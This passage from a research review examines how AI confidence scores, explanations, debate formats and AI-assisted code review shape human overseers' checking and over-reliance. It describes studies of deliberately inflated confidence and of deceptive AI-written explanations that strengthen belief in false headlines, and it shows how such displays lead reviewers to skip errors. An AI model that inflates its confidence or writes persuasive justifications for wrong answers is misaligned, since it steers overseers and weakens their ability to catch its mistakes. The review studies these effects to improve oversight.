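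A display can also be perfectly calibrated without helping the reviewer choose which items to check. In this example, 73% of the items are right, so showing "73%" beside every one would give an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a score called AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

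### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues used both measures to compare models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. The 301 participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not its internal confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

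The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers of the ordinary explanations barely beat chance, at 0.59 to 0.60. Their estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' own, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. So the models had useful information about their own errors that their explanations did not convey. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the answers were wrong more often than in ordinary use. Newer models may also explain themselves differently.

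In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with a version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident in answers with surer wording. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the added length did not make them better at telling which answers were right. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

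The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two agreed. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose their own answers, those answers were no more accurate. Most participants did not know the subjects well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

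### Expressions of doubt

People may do better if they can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For two of these groups, half of the answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

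| | No AI | AI without doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

People did best without the AI, unsurprisingly, given how often it was wrong. Among those who saw its answers, people shown first-person doubt ("I'm not sure") agreed with it less and were more accurate than people shown no doubt. The changes with impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") were smaller and could be due to chance. The differences between the two kinds of doubt could also be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that first-person doubt reduces over-reliance more.

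The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It probably helped by making people more careful. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for about 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

Doubt expressed at random makes people less accurate when the AI is right. In an exploratory analysis, impersonal doubt raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% on questions the AI got wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% on those it got right. If people behaved the same way with a better system, random doubt would reduce their overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person doubt, which had smaller effects in both directions, the threshold is about 74%. A more accurate system would need to express doubt mainly on questions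 it is likely to get wrong.

Developers may also have a commercial reason to leave out expressions of doubt. Participants who saw the system express doubt in the first person were less willing to use it in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt expressed).

More detailed displays of uncertainty can reduce checking. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight medical questions, again with an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw no display of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability.

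People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no display (73.0% against 67.4%). People who saw the step-by-step diagram did not agree more often, but they searched the web less and clicked a link for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no display. The researchers suggest that these participants judged the answer's reliability from the diagram itself. One wrote that they had not verified anything because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information".

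None of the displays reliably changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The experiment shows that people can rely on a display meant to encourage caution instead of looking at the evidence. It does not show that the level of detail alone caused these effects, because the displays also looked different and their scores came from different methods.

### When a score improves decisions

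Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested well-calibrated numerical confidence scores. Their 72 participants used census data, such as age and occupation, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their own prediction, received help from an AI model, then chose between its prediction and their own. Some saw a statement that the model was right "N times out of 10" on similar people.

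As intended, participants who saw the AI's confidence scores adopted its predictions more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas those who didn't see the scores adopted its predictions about equally often at every confidence level. However, the scores did not improve the joint accuracy of the participants and the AI.

The reason seems to be that people and the model found the same cases hard. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate than they were even where its confidence was lowest. Overriding an answer shown with 60% confidence helps only if the person is more than 60% likely to be right about that case. When the model was highly confident, people rarely disagreed with it, so trusting it more could improve their accuracy only slightly.

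Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the model and telling those participants they had done so. This didn't help either, but the advantage was small, since withholding marital status lowered the model's accuracy on a separate test set by only one percentage point.

A confidence score is more likely to help an overseer who has information the model lacks, such as a doctor who has examined the patient or a developer who can run the program. They can use the score to decide when to use that information. Someone who can't check an answer independently can still pass low-scoring items to someone who can, but participants in these experiments did not have that option.

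One small experiment did find a benefit. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), people making meal decisions for diabetes became more accurate when they saw confidence levels, without a significant change in trust. Only 18 people saw this display, and they had already answered each question twice, once alone and once with the AI's suggestion, so the confidence levels may not explain all of the improvement.

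Some people pay little attention to confidence scores. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the confidence shown with each prediction had little effect on trust, while the model's stated and observed accuracy mattered more. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found something similar among 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. On questions the teams answered together, the humans gave an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, then chose a final answer.

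An AI's confidence score did not strongly predict whether teams switched to its answer. An annotator who watched recordings of the matches found that teams cited the score in only 2.2% of decisions to revise an answer, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AIs and 35.0% for their own knowledge. The scores may have influenced players who did not mention them, and nobody varied the scores experimentally.

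Teams were probably wise to ignore the agents' confidence scores. When they did rely on them, they were right 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the agents, and the agents' calibration varied widely, so a score of 93% from one was not comparable to 87% from another. In another part of the game, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, and the human players immediately asked to mute it. Overseers who see such an error can learn to discount the system's scores, but they may never see one if they check only low-confidence answers.

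### Drift in people's confidence in themselves

People's confidence in their own judgment tends to move toward an AI's confidence score, even when that score is well calibrated. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people each make 120 income predictions, the first 40 alone, the next 40 with an AI, and the last 40 alone again. In the middle stage, the AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants recorded their own prediction and confidence on every item before they saw the AI's.

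During the middle stage, participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's. They stated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer to each item, so this was a general change in how sure they felt, not a reaction to particular advice. Some of the change persisted after the AI was gone. Accuracy did not change reliably across the three stages.

The study had no comparison group that worked alone throughout, so practice may explain some of the change. But practice would not easily explain why people's confidence partly returned to its earlier level when the AI was removed.

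The drift can make people overconfident. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own, so someone who began 65% confident and moved toward 80% would have become less well calibrated, while someone who began at 95% would have become better calibrated. Li and colleagues report that the drift affected people's calibration, which in turn affected the quality of joint decisions. In one version of their experiment, the final answer came from whichever party was more confident, so a person who became surer without becoming more accurate would override the AI more often when the AI was right.

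Telling participants after each item whether they had been right reduced the drift. With this feedback, their confidence in the last stage was no longer reliably closer to the AI's than at the start. Many overseers aren't told which of their approvals were mistakes. Their confidence is then a less independent guide to what needs checking, because the system has helped set it.

### Confidence inflated on purpose

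If people give good advice too little weight, a designer can improve their decisions by overstating how confident the advice is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks, including recognizing sarcasm and identifying a city from a photograph. They used the averaged answers of earlier participants as a stand-in for an AI system. These answers were right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

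When shown the system's unaltered confidence, people changed their response at all only about half the time. Their accuracy rose from 64–73%, depending on the task, to 74–77%, but they would have scored higher by copying the advice. The researchers built a statistical model of how people respond to advice, then used it to choose a formula for altering the displayed confidence. The formula can raise the confidence but never changes which answer the system recommends. One possible setting multiplies the odds by about 2.7, turning 60% into 80% and 80% into 92%. In trials with new participants, the inflated figures improved people's final accuracy and made them more confident.

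An AI's inflated confidence can help a person get more answers right if the AI is right more often than the person when they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 200 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 130 of them. If the person switches to the AI's answer half the time, whether or not it is right, they get 100 correct answers. If inflated confidence makes them switch 80% of the time, they get 118.

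| | Switches 50% of the time | Switches 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (130) | 65 correct | 104 correct |
| AI wrong (70) | 35 correct | 14 correct |
| All (200) | 100 correct | 118 correct |

The total improves, but the person resists only 14 of the AI's 70 errors instead of 35. The inflation is a form of steering, even though it is well meant, because people switch to the AI's answer more often whether it is right or wrong. It is also hidden, because it works by getting people to believe a false figure. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not currently suitable for practical use.

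It is especially unsuitable for overseers. At the setting described above, the formula would turn a calibrated 75% into 89%. A reviewer who rechecks only items below 80% would then skip all 600 items in the earlier example, including the 150 errors.

The benefit may not last, either. Participants in the data used to build the method never learned which answers were right, so they could not find out how reliable a displayed 90% was. Overseers who did find out would presumably start to discount the figures, including accurate ones. If the AI is usually right when it disagrees with people, a designer could tell them so directly and report how often each has been right.

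## Explanations and arguments shown with an answer

An overseer can use a confidence score to decide which answers to check. With an explanation, they can also check the reasons given for an answer. Whether they do depends on the trade-off described earlier for automated aids, in which a check is worthwhile only if its expected benefit, *pdL*, exceeds its effort, *c*.

Explanations can affect both sides of this inequality. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20% of items (*p*), a check finds 90% of its errors (*d*), and each uncaught error does as much harm as losing ten minutes of work (*L*). A check is then worth up to 0.2 × 0.9 × 10, or 1.8 minutes. If checking means redoing a three-minute task, a sensible overseer accepts the answer without checking. If an explanation cuts the check to 30 seconds, they should check. But the explanation may also sound so competent that the overseer thinks the AI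 is wrong on only 5% of items. A check then seems worth only 27 seconds, so they skip it, although the AI makes as many errors as before.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this account with mazes. Participants had to pick the true exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

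In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. On the largest mazes, those who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. On the small mazes the path made no difference, as the researchers had predicted, because people could easily find the exit themselves. The researchers had also expected a benefit on the medium mazes, but found none.

In a second experiment, people saw the same path as a list of directions ("left, left, up..."). Following the list took more effort than tracing a line, and people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the drawn path, about as many as people who saw no explanation. This could be why explanations make no difference in many other experiments. If following the AI's reasoning takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to follow it.

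Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source. The reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but the reader can't tell that from the highlighted praise. This explanation looks like the first one, but it doesn't let the reader verify the label.

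The same explanation can verify the answer to one question but not another. A path drawn through a maze proves that an exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest of three, which would require the shortest path to each. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. A justification made up afterwards is useful if the reader can check it, while a complete list of a large model's numerical weights is accurate but doesn't help.

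Checkable explanations can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right on only 10% of items but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. A person who scores 80% alone would accept the correct answers and solve the rest unaided, scoring 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Fok and Weld also list 29 published comparisons. In five, they judge that the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and in three the AI's answers and confidence scores produced the gain without any explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing the results, which makes this pattern less convincing. They also count a quiz-game experiment among the five successes, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and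 colleagues, 2020), which Fok and Weld co-wrote, lists the game among tasks on which the AI would have done better alone.

### The Google DeepMind fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an explanation help by showing different parts to different people. Their raters judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the fact-checker's confidence. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

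The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Its accuracy on these was only 60.5%. An organization that let the AI handle the easy cases would send sentences like these to people. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, rated them. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, along with warnings that it could be misleading. The table gives the accuracy of the unaided group and the effects of seven of the displays.

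| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no reliable change) |
| Verdict | Higher | No reliable change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Lower |
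| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Only the search results with quotations reliably raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. (The unaided group's figures are slightly inconsistent, since 71.3% and 61.5% should average about 67% on this set, not 69.3%.) The fuller displays helped more than the quotations when the AI was right, but they caused over-reliance when it was wrong, so they produced no reliable gain overall.

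Like reasoning, a confidence score also caused over-reliance. People who saw a verdict with only a confidence score were less accurate on sentences the AI got wrong. The verdict alone had no reliable effect on those sentences, so people seem to have found a verdict more persuasive when something supported it.

The quotations may have been safe partly because they were often good. An AI can find the right web page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and the quotation then helps the rater correct the mistake. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the verdict was right, not by whether the quotations were misleading, so their results don't show how well people would resist quotations an AI had selected to support a false claim.

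The benefit also disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round, with an average of 471 people per group from the same pool, unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences had risen to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and the fullest display made raters less accurate than those working unaided. Experienced raters could probably find good evidence themselves, so the quotations added little, while the AI's verdicts on these sentences were still often wrong.

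Between these rounds, the researchers used the AI's verdicts on sentences where it was confident and, on the rest, the majority vote of raters who saw quotations. This combination was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. But the aided ratings came later than the unaided ones, and some of the raters had taken part before, so practice may account for some of the two-point improvement.

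### Source passages and written justifications

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared quotations with explanations in a different task. They gave 162 people facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

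| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments correct overall | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last two rows follow from the acceptance and accuracy figures if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People who saw explanations caught about half as many wrong answers as those who saw the paragraphs. The differences in overall accuracy are small enough that they could be due to chance, because accepting nearly every answer gives fairly good accuracy when 70% of the answers are right.

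The calculated rates also imply that the explanations hardly affected people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *d′*, which measures this ability, is about 1.97 for the article group, 1.87 for the paragraphs group and 1.83 for the explanations group. The explanations mostly changed how readily people accepted answers. The explanations group also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the article group did (5.4 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale), although they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted their sources.

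The explanations had an unfair advantage because participants believed they were independent checks and couldn't open the article to test them. Participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The researchers had actually instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes pointed out the error anyway.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants considered eight claims. For each claim, all of them saw an AI verdict and a certainty score, and could click to open two source documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

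| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. People who saw the explanations read less, but they didn't use wrong verdicts reliably more often. Some participants used the explanations and documents together. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

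The contrast between the two experiments suggests that explanations do more harm when they replace the source than when they appear beside it. However, the DeepMind raters over-relied on the AI even though they saw quotations beside its reasoning. The DeepMind study compared them with people who saw no AI output, whereas everyone in the experiment by Warren and colleagues saw a verdict. The verdict itself may therefore have misled all three groups in that experiment, and adding an explanation may have made little difference.

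### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Early experiments overstated how much explanations helped because the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which people scored 51.1% alone, the AI scored 87.0%, and people with the AI and its explanations scored 74.6%.

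Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy further. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out.

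Written reasoning had a similar effect on a task that requires professional judgment. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, with help from an AI that was right on 80% of the items. The table covers only the items on which the AI was wrong.

| Share of judgments that were wrong | Tutors | Others |
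|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% |

More than half of these mistakes would probably have happened without the AI, but its verdicts made people's judgments on these items worse, and adding written reasoning made them worse still. Highlighting made no reliable difference. Neither kind of explanation improved overall accuracy, and both slowed people down, from six or seven seconds per item with only a verdict to at least ten with an explanation.

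The tutors accepted fewer wrong verdicts than the others did, but they also rejected more of the correct ones and were no more accurate when working alone. Their resistance seems to have come from general skepticism rather than greater skill at the task.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of its correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice. The experiment also tested showing some participants two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications, along with the overall verdict.

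Seeing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. It changed people's decisions only when the two verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement didn't indicate whether the AI was right. Participants had no way to know this, and agreement between independent sources usually suggests that they are right. But both verdicts came from the same model, so they could both be wrong for the same reason.

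An explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers tend to come with better explanations than wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and readers find its explanations convincing for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a convincing explanation raises the probability that the answer is right from 70% to only 73%. If 10% of wrong answers came with a convincing explanation, the probability would rise to 96%. Language models' explanations are closer to the first example, because the models can write a fluent case for almost anything.

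In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in which 80 crowdworkers checked claims. Participants relied too much on the language model when its explanation was wrong. The researchers warn that such explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the retrieved passages, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

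*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested deliberately false explanations. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, complete the phrase "This is false because..." for true headlines and "This is true because..." for false ones. 1,192 people rated their belief in headlines before and after seeing the AI's output. Some saw only a false label, and others also saw a deceptive explanation.

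The deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones, and they could strengthen belief in misinformation. One possible reason is that honest explanations had less room to change people's minds. A person who already believes a true headline can't become much more convinced of it, but a false explanation can greatly weaken that belief. The deceptive explanations required no special skill or training, only a prompt that specified the wrong conclusion. An AI that justifies an honest mistake may produce much the same text.

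### Arguments for both sides

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people would be less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers if they also saw the case for another answer. In their pilot experiment, 150 people judged beer reviews. Highlighting only the words that supported the AI's verdict made people slightly more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Also highlighting the words for the opposite verdict weakened this effect, perhaps because people no longer stopped at a positive opening sentence and missed a negative ending. But overall accuracy was better with the one-sided highlights.

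In the main experiment, Bansal and colleagues tested a compromise that showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy either. Jain and colleagues read the experiments by Bansal's and Si's teams as evidence that explanations contrasting two answers reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

The opposing arguments in the DeepMind study were a simple form of debate, a proposed oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The arguments didn't cause over-reliance, but they also didn't help when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored them. The display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and the developers had not trained the model to argue both sides. A better debate might work, and Jain and colleagues note that in earlier research debate helped when the debaters knew something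 the judge didn't.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a short explanation. The tasks included science questions, long documents and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

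Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Accuracy on the questions it had answered wrongly rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the definition used here, because people did no worse on those questions than without help. The result is still disappointing, because a second answer is most useful when the first is wrong, and people tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second even when it was correct.

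The same study tried breaking each question into smaller ones and giving people those the model was unsure about. This seemed to help with long documents, but it made no difference to how well people detected deception. The model divided the conversations by topic, producing questions about gardening advice, for example, but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Because the system chose the questions, people could answer all of them and still miss the deception.

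### Why the findings differ

Explanations reduced over-reliance when they exposed the AI's errors and checking them was much easier than doing the task. They increased over-reliance when they made arguments that readers couldn't easily check. In a small follow-up to the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the errors obvious by turning the AI's path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong suggestion, even on the largest mazes.

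However, a system that could reliably mark its own mistakes in blue could avoid making them. An overseer is more likely to get this kind of help from a separate check, such as running a program to see whether it crashes. Many judgments have no such check. Fok and Weld point out that no explanation can verify a prediction that someone will commit another crime, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. So the maze results show how much a good explanation can help, but not how often overseers will get one.

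Paying people more for correct answers can also persuade them to check the AI's suggestions. In another maze experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The bonus in the emissions experiment described earlier had no such effect, perhaps partly because some participants lacked the accounting knowledge to spot the errors.

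## Code review with AI assistance

In code review, a developer examines someone else's changes to a program before the team adopts them. Many teams now have an AI assistant comment on the changes first. A reviewer can check each comment by looking at the line it refers to, which is often easier than checking a general argument that the code is sound. But a reviewer who checks every comment carefully may still learn nothing about the lines without comments.

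### The steps of an assisted review

*A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues), a survey of research from 2013 to 2025, describes the usual steps in a review. An author submits a change, one or more reviewers comment on it, and the author revises the code and replies. Once a reviewer approves the result, the author merges it into the main program. An AI assistant usually comments soon after the author submits the change, so its comments are already there when a reviewer opens the change. The reviewer keeps, edits or dismisses them, adds others, and eventually approves the change.

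The assistant can redirect the reviewer's attention at several of these steps. Its comments draw the reviewer to certain lines, and judging those comments takes time that could have gone to other lines. If it ranks its comments by severity, the reviewer may adopt the same priorities. Once the author has dealt with every comment, the page shows no open problems, and the change looks ready to approve.

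If a change contains two faults and the assistant comments on only one, the other faulty line has no comment, just like a line the assistant checked and found sound. A reviewer who assumes the line is safe because it has no comment makes an omission error, and nothing later in the review prompts them to look again.

### An experiment with 29 developers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI's review affects the one a person writes. The 29 developers in the study had about 11 years of programming experience on average. They carried out 72 reviews of six small programs, such as a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe, each with a Java and a Python version. The researchers had planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. Most made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it, and about three in ten made it behave wrongly.

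The experiment had three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In one, developers had no assistance. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or extend. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review but presented it as AI output, to simulate a tool much better than any available at the time.

| | No assistance | GPT-4 review | Review listing every planted issue |
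|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (average) | none supplied | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (average) | none supplied | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines covered by all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

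In the average review, developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points. Their final reviews were longer than the unassisted ones but contained no more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3, though they agreed only modestly. The planted issues averaged 2.2, and the additional issues GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. For example, GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was already fairly clear, but missed a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal, which is base 16.

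Neither kind of supplied review saved time. The assisted reviews took longer on average, although the difference could be due to chance. Even with a perfect list, developers had to read each point and check it against the code. Developers were about equally confident in their reviews in all three conditions.

Developers given GPT-4's review kept looking for problems and added almost five points of their own to the review on average, but they concentrated on the lines it had already mentioned. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had found half of the other 58%, the rate at which unassisted developers found issues in general, their total would have been about 71%. Their actual total was about 50%, which implies that they found only about 8 of the remaining 58 percentage points, or 14% of the issues GPT-4 had missed.

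This calculation is rough because it mixes an average with medians. The issues that GPT-4 missed were probably harder for people to find too, which would explain some of the apparent drop from 50% to 14%. The experiment was also small. In the researchers' statistical model, GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error ranges from half the odds to double. The experiment therefore can't rule out a sizable benefit or harm for the more serious issues.

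The narrower spread of lines matters most when several people review the same change. If two unassisted reviewers each independently find half the issues, together they find 75%. Suppose instead that both start from the same AI review, which contains 42% of the issues, and each independently finds 14% of the rest. Each still ends up with about half the issues, but together they have only about 57%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult issues, so 75% is too optimistic, but the second reviewer still adds less when both have the same starting point.

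Redirecting reviewers' attention can also help. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. In another, by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files that came first. If an assistant could identify the riskiest code, it could use both effects to direct reviewers there.

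### Newer review tools

GPT-4 is long out of date. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., October 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half the changes, a human reviewer had spotted the bug before the author merged the code, while in the other half it was found only after the merge. AI agents reviewed the changes without being told that they contained bugs, and a panel of three AI models judged whether the agents' comments identified the bugs.

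In its first five comments, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified 47.7% five months earlier. The newer agent took about ten minutes and cost about $3 per change. It identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from one large company's private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project, or what happens when the program runs. Agents also did worse on large changes and on changes meant to fix another bug.

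An agent that misses a bug may still comment on the file containing it. Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in 56.2%. In about a quarter of runs, then, a reviewer would have seen a comment on that file about a different problem.

Some comments would have reassured reviewers that faulty code was correct. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model endorsed a faulty condition because the author's description and a note in the code both claimed that it worked as intended. In another project, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a similar failure in a small test with planted bugs. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, but all five AI reviews of it commented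 on sorting instead and declared the code correct. A reviewer who reads such a comment has to notice the bug and also overrule the assistant.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark, but they did not test people working with the agent. The estimate combines the half of the bugs that reviewers had already caught with the agent's 64.2% of the other half:

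0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821

The joint rate of 82.1% assumes that reviewers would still catch everything they had caught without the agent. If they looked only at what the agent flagged, the rate would be 71.9%, and it would be lower if they dismissed some of its correct comments. The 2024 experiment suggests that reviewers with an agent miss some of what they would have caught alone, so 82.1% is better read as an upper limit for reviewers who search no harder than before.

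The benchmark also measures only whether an agent finds one known bug. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the results don't show how many of its other comments were useful.

### Attention to code labeled as AI-written

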